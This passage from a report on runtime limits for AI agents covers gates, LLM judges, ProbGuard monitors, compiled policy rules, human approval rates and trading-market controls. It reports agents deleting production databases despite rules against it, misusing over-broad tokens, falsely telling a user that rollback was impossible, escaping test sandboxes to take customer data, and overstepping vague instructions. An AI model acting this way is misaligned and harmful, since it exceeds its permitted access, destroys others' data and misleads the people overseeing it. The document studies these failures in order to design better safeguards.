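|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 3-billion model, threshold 50 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| 7-billion model, threshold 70 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The strict gate worked mainly because it blocked most of what the agent tried to do. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the strict gate blocked 85 per cent of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent. The milder gate did little damage, but its effect on attacks could be due to chance. Although Gemma 2 9B scored well on the list of instructions, it did not significantly reduce attacks at any of the three thresholds Ray tried.

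Ray also compared matched episodes with and without the gate, using the 389 in which attacks had some chance of success. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and 5 only when it was on. With the milder gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray's explanation is that a block sends the agent down a different path, which may lead to a different attack. Some of these cases may be ordinary variation, since two ungated runs of the same 389 episodes produced 45 and 38 successful attacks.

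### Estimating the chance of a later violation

A judge assesses the current action, which is sometimes too late. The controller of the hot-water tank, for example, has to stop filling it before it is full. The tank's shield relied on a known model of the flow. In *PROBGUARD*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) instead learn a model from recordings of the agent at work. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

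1. An expert picks a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen.
2. Software converts each recorded run into a sequence of symbolic states, which are combinations of those facts.
3. It counts how often each state follows each other state and turns the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one.
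4. While the robot works, the monitor looks up its current state and calculates the probability that it will stay safe.
5. If that probability is below a threshold, the monitor intervenes.

Suppose the stove is on and there are three states: the robot is in the kitchen, it is away, or it has been away too long. Invented recordings give these counts for what happened one step later:

| Present state | Kitchen | Away | Away too long |
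|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 89 | 9 | impossible |
| Away | 49 | 29 | 19 |

ProbGuard adds one to the count of each possible transition so that an event missing from a small sample doesn't get a probability of zero. The robot then has a 0.9 probability of staying in the kitchen and a 0.1 probability of leaving. When it is away, it has a 0.5 probability of returning, 0.3 of staying away and 0.2 of overrunning.

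Let $p_n(s)$ be the probability of staying safe for the next $n$ steps from state $s$. For one step, it is 1 in the kitchen and 0.8 away. Longer horizons follow from shorter ones:

$$p_n(\text{kitchen}) = 0.9\,p_{n-1}(\text{kitchen}) + 0.1\,p_{n-1}(\text{away}),$$

$$p_n(\text{away}) = 0.5\,p_{n-1}(\text{kitchen}) + 0.3\,p_{n-1}(\text{away}).$$

Two steps give 0.98 and 0.74, and three steps give 0.956 and 0.712. With a threshold of 0.9 and a horizon of three steps, the monitor leaves the robot alone in the kitchen and intervenes as soon as it walks out, although it has not yet broken the rule. With a threshold of 0.7 it would not intervene in either state. (Without a horizon, this chain always reaches the unsafe state eventually, so a version with no time limit needs an extra state for a finished task.)

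In the example, a robot that left one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago are in the same state, so they get the same probability. ProbGuard's developers acknowledge that leaving out relevant history can bias the estimates. Adding facts to the states would help, but it would also increase the number of states, leaving fewer recordings for each.

The household tests used GPT-4o-mini and compared having the monitor stop the task with having it add a warning to the model's prompt.

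| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting nearly eliminated unsafe runs but left nine in ten tasks unfinished. Warnings balanced safety and task completion much better, but the model can ignore them, so they aren't strictly a runtime limit.

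ProbGuard was also tested on a simulated self-driving system, which doesn't use a language model. The monitor warned of every violation in seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. The longest warning came at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75 per cent. At 0.3, there were no false alarms, but the longest warning was 15.84 seconds, and one warning came only a hundredth of a second before the violation.

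ProbGuard's developers prove a bound on the error of the learned probabilities, given enough recordings. They calculate that even the weaker form of this guarantee needs between 185 and 1,016 recordings to limit the error to 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Their experiments used 30 per scenario, so the guarantee does not cover the models they tested.

### When a model writes the rules

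Models can also translate a written policy into fixed rules in advance. The gate is then quick and predictable, but it will contain any mistakes the models made in translation.

Wang and colleagues had o1, OpenAI's leading model at the time, write AgentSpec rules from descriptions of the risks and a few examples. The rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code. In the driving test they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while the hand-written rules had prevented them in all eight. One rule for fog and rain limited the car's speed only in the fast lane.

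For the household robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56 per cent and a recall of 70.96 per cent. Precision normally means the share of blocks that were correct, and recall the share of forbidden actions that were blocked. But the paper also describes 95.56 per cent as the share of risky cases the rules stopped, which would normally be recall, so the figures don't establish how often the rules blocked something harmless. In one case, o1 was given a vague guideline to avoid pouring liquids with unsafe results, and it banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A rule about sensitive configuration files was too narrow and covered only the files named in the examples.

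NOMOS, the compiler that Yu and colleagues built, treats such rules as drafts. It splits a policy into clauses, and a model matches each clause to conditions from a fixed list. The model does this five times, and the compiler keeps the rules that most of the runs produce. Ordinary software then checks whether each rule can work with the agent's tools and the inputs they accept.

Structural faults affected 29 of 79 draft rules for the airline policy and 7 of 53 for the shop policy. Some rules depended on an input that the tool doesn't have, and others required the customer's confirmation just to look something up. After repairs, votes and the removal of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could never have worked. A frontier model made some of the same mistakes.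 One of its airline rules required a login, but the system had no login tool, so the rule would have blocked all 14 tools.

A rule can pass these checks and still be backwards. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler instead banned payment requests for overdue bills, the only bills that should get them. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations through the gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Replaying successful runs reveals when a rule blocks too much, but not when it blocks too little.

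To measure violations, the researchers wrote a separate set of rules by hand, which avoids the circularity in the LeanGuard results. With the gate, violations fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent of the airline calls that changed data, and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent in the shop. The rates without the gate depend on how one reads the policy. If one "yes" from the customer may cover several changes announced together, the airline rate is 36.8 per cent. The gated airline agent made far fewer changes (116 instead of 353) but completed more tasks without a violation (47.6 per cent instead of 32.4). In the shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations came under two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules.

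Writing a second set of rules doesn't catch a mistake that both sets share. The airline forbids basic-economy passengers to change flights but allows them to upgrade their cabin. One tool makes both kinds of change, and the compiled rule and the hand-written rule each blocked both, so the two sets agreed on every wrongly blocked upgrade.

### Instructions that leave the boundary unstated

Everyday instructions often leave out the boundaries that a policy is meant to state. For example, "Delete the old branch" is clear only if there is just one old branch.

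Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested what agents do with such requests. They built 69 tasks in software operations, such as removing a stale branch or restarting a test service, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do, but the correct action stayed the same. Five combinations of model and agent software worked through the 2,208 prompts without asking for approval of each action, and a program compared the system before and after.

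The agents overstepped in 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of all runs, by changing the wrong thing or by doing more than the task required. Among the runs in which they acted, the range was 55.8 to 67.8 per cent. The main cause was an unclear target. When the instruction named the target in full, 67.9 per cent of the actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6 per cent when the description was vaguest. Greater possible damage hardly changed the agents' willingness to act, which was 65.5 per cent for contained systems and 64.0 per cent for shared or production ones.

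Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification in about 40 per cent of runs, but DeepSeek-v4 did so in under 2 per cent. The rate also depended on the agent software. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs with OpenAI's own software but in 10.5 per cent with another company's. The instructions were deliberately vague, so these rates don't predict how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

Other tests found similar behaviour on ordinary requests. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which four agents had to tidy a folder of five files, two of which were rubbish. Three of the agents also deleted a backup of login credentials. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (October 2026), a benchmark of leading coding agents, the highest rate of changes to unrelated files in file-management tasks was 21.5 per cent. The agents often appeared to have completed the task, so a test of the end result would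 not have revealed the problem.

A rule that permits deleting branches can't prevent any of this, because it doesn't specify which branch the user has in mind. One remedy is to let the agent change only what the user named. Yu and colleagues tested rules of this kind in AgentDojo's four settings, and the effect on task completion varied widely. In the travel setting, completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 75.0 to 70.0 per cent. In the workplace chat setting, the rules stopped every attack, but completion fell from 90.5 to 14.3 per cent. Chat users often ask an agent to act on a link or channel that it has to find by reading messages, and the rule can't distinguish such a target from one an attacker planted.

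### A correct cap that still lets 4,500 out

The rule that permits payments to accounts in the user's payment history can also let through payments the user didn't request. In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs with the NOMOS gate, the agent followed an injected instruction to pay someone the user had paid before, and the gate correctly applied the written policy and allowed the payment. With a second model, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments totaled $41,250. Most of that came from four $10,000 transfers in a task where the user had only asked a question.

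The assistant's cap of 1,000 per recipient would have stopped those four transfers, but it has a gap too. If the assistant pays 900 to each of five recipients in one day, every payment passes and 4,500 leaves the account. The gate has applied the rule correctly, and the rule matches what the owner wrote. But an owner who sets a cap of 1,000 probably wants to limit the total loss in a day, and this cap doesn't, because the assistant can pay more recipients.

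The checks described so far would not find the problem. The cap can fire, so it passes Ray's test for rules that never take effect. It uses inputs that the transfer tool has, so it would pass Yu and colleagues' structural checks. Replaying good runs wouldn't help either, because the rule doesn't block too much. Someone has to ask how much money could leave the account in a day while every rule holds. The owner can then add a second limit:

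```
on transfer(to, amount):
    if paid_today(to) + amount > 1000: block
    if paid_today(everyone) + amount > 2000: escalate
```

The first two payments of 900 now pass, and the third waits for approval. The same limit will also delay legitimate payments on a day when five suppliers are due 900 each, so the owner still has to decide whether delaying legitimate payments is worse than letting improper ones through.

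### Combining judges with fixed rules

The best argument for judges is that some policies depend on meaning. In one of Yu and colleagues' travel runs, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named for another purpose. The rule checked the address and let the email through. A judge given both the request and the email could have recognised that the user never asked to send card numbers. A judge might also flag five payments to new recipients in ten minutes as suspicious, even if no one had written a rule about it, provided it receives the whole series and not one payment at a time.

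People can find errors in fixed rules by reading the rules. The basic-economy mistake is visible in a single line of the rule file, and correcting that line fixes the mistake for every future call. A judge's errors, by contrast, are scattered over individual cases and can change when the company switches models. Yu and colleagues tested a verifier that reads the whole conversation before each change to the data. With a frontier model, the agent completed about as many tasks as under the fixed gate, but the runs took 74 per cent longer. With a smaller local model, it completed 16 per cent of tasks in all five attempts, compared with 32 per cent under the fixed gate.

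Errors that can be found by reading may still go unnoticed, but judges proved useful as reviewers that help people find them. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 160 calls that their hand-written rules had already assessed. Counting only the clauses that the rules were meant to cover, the two disagreed on 77 calls. The judge was wrong on the facts in 30 of these. For example, it treated bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old for a 24-hour cancellation window. Another 43 depended on how one reads the policy, and one remained unresolved. The last 3 were real misses by the rules, and the researchers added two rules to fix them. A similar review of the gate's refusals exposed the basic-economy mistake. A judge that makes this many errors would be a poor gate, but it can still help as a reviewer by pointing people to cases worth checking.

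While the agent is running, rules usually decide whatever they can, and a judge decides the rest. In Ray's design, the judge doesn't control the assistant's cap or revocation policy, so its errors can't loosen them.

The gate can also reduce false blocks by looking up the address before it calls the judge. The privacy policy restricts only email to unapproved addresses, so the judge can skip the rest. Suppose the assistant sends 200 harmless emails in a day, 180 of them to approved addresses, and the judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of the emails it checks. Checking only the 20 emails to unapproved addresses would produce about one false block, compared with about 10 if the judge checked all 200. The owner is also more likely to look at one held email properly than at ten.

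## What deployed agents and incident reports show

An agent that deletes the wrong file in a benchmark harms nobody, but deployed agents work with real passwords and other people's data. The people supervising them are usually busy with something else. Evidence about deployed agents comes from incident reports and companies' measurements of ordinary sessions. Incident reports help identify which limit was missing, but they are a poor guide to how often agents cause harm.

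### Deleted databases and a gym waiting list

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit that could change both his code and his live database. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent deleted the database anyway, during a code freeze, as Nolan reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025).

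The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and apparently nothing kept an agent doing development work away from production data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible", as California Insider reported in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Lemkin recovered the data with a rollback, which the agent had told him was impossible, according to the blogger Jack Vanlightly. A gate therefore also shouldn't rely on the model to determine whether an action is reversible.

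PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database on 24 April 2026. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Techzine reports that the agent had a problem with its credentials and tried to solve it with another access token. The company had intended that token for a limited function, but it carried broad permissions at Railway, the cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a single call deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds.

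According to Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database*, the agent also had a written rule against destructive or irreversible actions without permission. It made the call anyway, and the token allowed it. The outage lasted 30 hours. Railway's chief executive helped to restore the data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken. The model wrote that list afterwards, in reply to a question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted and explains less than the token's permissions do.

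The third case harmed someone who had nothing to do with the agent. An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permits. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. ABC News reported the case on 10 August 2026, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, described it the next day.

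ASD advises individuals to review and approve what their agents do, particularly when other people or outside services are involved. An approval request might have prevented the removal, but the person asked to approve it stood to gain from it. The booking system could impose a firmer limit by refusing any attempt by one customer to change another's place. ASD separately advises businesses to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly.

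The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something") describes a September 2026 case in which a developer had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, correct and test copies of some files without touching the originals. Ten similar tasks had gone well. In the eleventh, the test area contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the live files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 live files. It also destroyed the stored copies in the project's Git repository, which developers use to restore earlier versions.

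A sandbox that allowed changes only in the test area could have prevented this, provided it handled pointers correctly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that such a check must find where a pointer leads before comparing that location with the permitted folders. The evidence for this incident is weaker than for the others. The developer reported that the deletion took 103 seconds, but TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* took this account from a Reddit post that no longer exists.

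At Replit, at PocketOS and in the developer's project, the agent had enough access to break a rule that existed only in words. Narrower access would have stopped all three deletions, regardless of why the model proposed them. This is easy to see in hindsight. Many other companies probably have a token with excessive permissions but have never had an accident, so their cases go unreported.

Agents under test have also caused harm outside their test environments. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent left its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In November, WorkOS, a provider of infrastructure for software developers, attributed a breach to a security researcher's test agent. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports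 that the agent had been evaluated on cybersecurity benchmarks and, by the researcher's account, was never meant to contact WorkOS. It first gained access to an internal sales tool on 25 October and retrieved customer records in bulk on 30 October. WorkOS noticed that day and removed public access to the tool, but this could not make the copied records private again.

### False reports, late reports and missing denominators

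Some incidents attributed to AI agents did not involve AI. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted a whole season of a reality show. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved, as Priestley explained in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026).

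Incident databases can repeat such mistakes or add their own. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin recovered the data. Anyone using that entry to study how often agents cause irreversible harm would wrongly include this case.

Other incidents become known late. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed four more cases, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards. A company that knows of no incidents in the past quarter may therefore still have had some.

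The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI agent or bot took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, Chandler cites the count as evidence that such behaviour has increased. But the number of people using agents also grew quickly over those months. Claude Code's user base alone doubled between January and mid-February 2026, which would roughly double the number of incidents even if each session were as safe as before.

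Calculating how often agents cause incidents requires a count of all their actions, but hardly anyone counts the uneventful ones. An agent that deleted a law professor's syllabus while renumbering pages made the news (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*), but an agent that renumbers pages correctly doesn't.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to providing a baseline for incident reports. It examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface in late 2025 and early 2026. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. About 8,000 of the actions, or 0.8 per cent, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

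Claude itself classified the calls, and for privacy reasons the researchers could not read them to check. They also could not tell whether an action such as a financial trade was real or simulated. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version of a file. The share of irreversible calls would be much higher for the email and payments assistant.

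### How often people approve

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran most commands or changed a file. This is the simplest form of escalation, and it produces many requests. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of them. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither publication gives the total number of requests.

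A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If three requests in a thousand are dangerous, a fully attentive user approves 99.7 per cent of all requests. To measure attention, someone has to insert a request that the user should refuse.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for what they knew was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic check, a model that judges each proposed action, and the check blocked 89 per cent. The published totals are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

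| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that got past the automatic check. Adding a tired person after the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to only 89.6 per cent.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Some of that fall may be because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, and so make up more of the later group. The early figure is perhaps more worrying, because even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

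The testers had no files of their own at stake, so real users might be more careful. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful too. Anthropic published the study in the announcement that made its automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the result. An independent team could repeat the experiment fairly cheaply.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

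Many users stop answering approval requests. In Anthropic's autonomy study, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. The data covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025.

By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Most of those rules were very broad. About 43 per cent of users had approved programs that run code in languages such as Python, which in practice permits nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off completely. If a limit requires approval too often, users may therefore bypass it or turn it off.

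Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent, and argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving every action.

Interrupting works for an agent heading slowly in the wrong direction, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was gone in nine seconds. By January 2026, the longest 0.1 per cent of turns lasted over 45 minutes, and few people watch a screen for that long. The reasons for interrupting also had little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per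 cent).

The same study found that people were involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

### Sandboxes and automatic checks

Making most actions harmless can reduce the number of permission requests. In October 2025 Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced an optional sandbox for Claude Code. In the sandbox, the agent can change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers, and it asks for permission only when it needs to go beyond these limits. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission requests by 84 per cent.

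A user who previously got 100 requests a day would then get 16. That is far fewer interruptions, but the figure does not measure safety. Anthropic did not report whether its staff read the remaining requests more carefully.

The sandbox also needs suitable rules. Anthropic describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, that allowed files to be sent out through an address on the approved list. The address belonged to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to function. The sandbox enforced its list correctly, but the list did not restrict what the agent could do at an approved address.

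Anthropic's other approach replaces the person with a judge. Its automatic check lets harmless actions such as reading files through without review, along with edits inside the project folder. For the rest, a quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a wrong decision. These were the results in March 2026:

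| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks but more than doubles the misses, the trade-off that the Neyman-Pearson frontier describes. Anthropic calls the 17 per cent "the honest number", because the 52 actions came from its employees' sessions. With so few examples, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history.

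Anthropic's 0.4 per cent seems to contradict the 9.7 per cent that Sistla and colleagues measured for the same product, but Anthropic counted single calls and they counted whole runs. If errors are independent, the probability of at least one false block in a run of 25 calls is

$$1 - (1 - 0.004)^{25} \approx 9.5\%.$$

Both figures could therefore be right. A false block is also a fairly minor problem here, because the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product goes back to asking the user. If no user is available, it fails closed by ending the session.

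Evidence from real sessions is weaker. From May to June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also excludes unflagged sessions, and the safety systems may not flag sessions equally well in both modes.

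OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested both products in July 2026 with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time when the model had full access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review, so the check stopped more than two thirds of the otherwise successful attacks. Attacks on Anthropic's newest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time without the check and never with it. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the Codex figure may be out of date.

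### What a person can catch

Human approval can still be useful, despite the paid testers' poor performance. Anthropic's test set of 52 overeager actions exists partly because employees had refused them. Sometimes only a person is suited to judge an action. In one example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared computer cluster, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. No rule written in advance contains the name of the right job, but the person who started it would spot the mistake immediately.

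Approval depends on the approver understanding the request. Anthropic argues that approvals are workable for Claude Code because most users are developers who can read commands. It doesn't expect the same of Cowork users, so that product runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with access only to folders the user has chosen. The payments assistant is an easier case because its owner can understand "pay 500 to this supplier" even if they can't read code.

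Approval also fails when someone has deceived the approver. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful request that looked like routine work. The agent carried it out in 24 of 25 repeats. The request came from the legitimate user, so there was no basis for the model to refuse it or for a check based on the user's intentions to block it. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on files and network access would have helped.

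### Choosing what to ask

The obvious remedy is to send people fewer requests. If this only restored their early-session alertness, the tester study suggests they would catch 17 per cent of dangerous commands instead of 5, which is still far too few to rely on. The remaining requests must also be ones that people will think about.

There is some evidence that people treat requests to approve a plan differently from requests to approve a single action. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of requests to approve single actions. A plan appears once, in ordinary language, when it is still easy to change. People probably reject most plans because they want something done another way, rather than because they have noticed a danger. The 39 per cent rejection rate therefore shows that people read plans, but it does not show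 that they would catch a harmful one.

Other checkpoints depend on the consequences of an action. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses the automatic check for all his coding but reviews by hand anything that affects another team. This is an account of one satisfied customer in the company's own publicity, and it doesn't measure errors. The reasoning is sound, though, because other teams can't easily undo changes they don't know about. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

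A company can also track how often its approvers refuse requests and how quickly they answer. Someone who approves a request in half a second almost certainly hasn't read it. Refusal rates are harder to interpret, since a rate near zero could mean that nobody reads the requests or that the agent rarely proposes anything wrong. Whether such monitoring makes approvers more careful is an open question.

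Planted requests, like those in the tester study, directly measure an approver's attention. The owner of the payments assistant could have someone occasionally add an invented supplier to the payments awaiting approval, with the transfer disabled. If the owner approves the invented supplier, the real payments approved that week are worth checking again.

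## Limits already required of automated trading, aircraft and vehicles

A fast trading computer can complete more than a thousand trades a second, so no person could approve its orders one at a time. Stock market regulators therefore require automatic limits on orders, and UN rules require similar limits for cars that steer themselves. In aviation, such limits are one way to get approval for software that engineers cannot fully verify.

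### The US market access rule

In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. The rule, published as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (SEC, 2010), covers every broker or dealer that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers use their access.

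The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from a case against the broker Knight Capital, describes what the rule requires. A broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to stop orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for a customer or for the broker itself. The controls must also stop erroneous orders, such as duplicates and orders outside set limits on price or size. The broker chooses the limits, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

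Suppose a broker gives a customer a credit limit of $1,000,000 and refuses any order to buy at more than 9.5 per cent above the best price on offer. The customer has bought shares worth $700,000 today and has unfilled orders worth another $200,000. A new order arrives for 10,000 shares at $15 each, when the best offer is $14.50. If $a$ is the best offer, $p$ the order's price, $q$ the number of shares, $E$ the completed purchases, $O$ the unfilled orders and $L$ the credit limit, the order has to pass two tests:

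$$p \le 1.095\,a \qquad\text{and}\qquad E + O + pq \le L.$$

The highest acceptable price is about $15.88, so the order passes the first test. It fails the second because the total, 700,000 + 200,000 + 150,000 = 1,050,000, is over the limit. A broker that counted only completed purchases would leave out the 200,000, get 850,000 and let the order through. AWS's example of three simultaneous transfers contains the same mistake, and some of Knight's limits did too.

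### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the market. The SEC traced the failure back nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a routing function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. The function relied on a counter that told it to stop once a customer's order was complete.
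2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.
3. From 27 July 2012 Knight installed new code on its eight servers in stages. The new code reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August, starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
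5. The eighth server then ran Power Peg without a working counter. It kept sending new orders to the market for customers whose orders were already complete.
6. Staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven good servers, which then began running Power Peg too.

Knight made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. It was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had to buy back about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million.

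Knight did have controls:

| Control | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on incoming customer orders | They came before the router, which produced the faulty orders |
| Price cap of 9.5 per cent | It did not cover orders received before the opening for the opening auction, as these were |
| $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares | No automatic control was linked to it |
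| Screen for monitoring risk | It showed positions only after trades, raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |

The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on order size would probably have caught few or none. A limit on the total position would have worked much better. If the positions built up evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within the first second. The SEC also suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, as the lost counter once did. That counter was part of the program it was supposed to limit, so an ordinary code change could disable it without anyone noticing.

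The market access rule had been fully in force since the end of November 2011, after its first requirements took effect that July. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, but it had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and it fixed only the system involved. In the certificate for 2012, the chief executive stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied, and he did not notice the error.

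The SEC imposed a $12 million penalty, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was small compared with the loss, so Knight already had a much stronger reason than the law to get its limits right. It traded for at least a year in breach of a rule that was meant to be a condition of trading, because nobody outside the firm had to approve its controls first. This one failure doesn't show that the rule is useless, because nobody publishes a count of the faulty orders that brokers' checks have refused since 2011.

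### Order limits and the kill function in the EU

The EU's rules are more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires an investment firm to set limits before it deploys a trading algorithm. These limits cover the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of trading venues it uses. A person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment.

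Several of its provisions address weaknesses like Knight's. A firm must count each order toward its limits as soon as it is sent, without waiting for a trade. It must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat, after which the system switches off automatically until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds, and someone independent of the trader must also monitor the activity.

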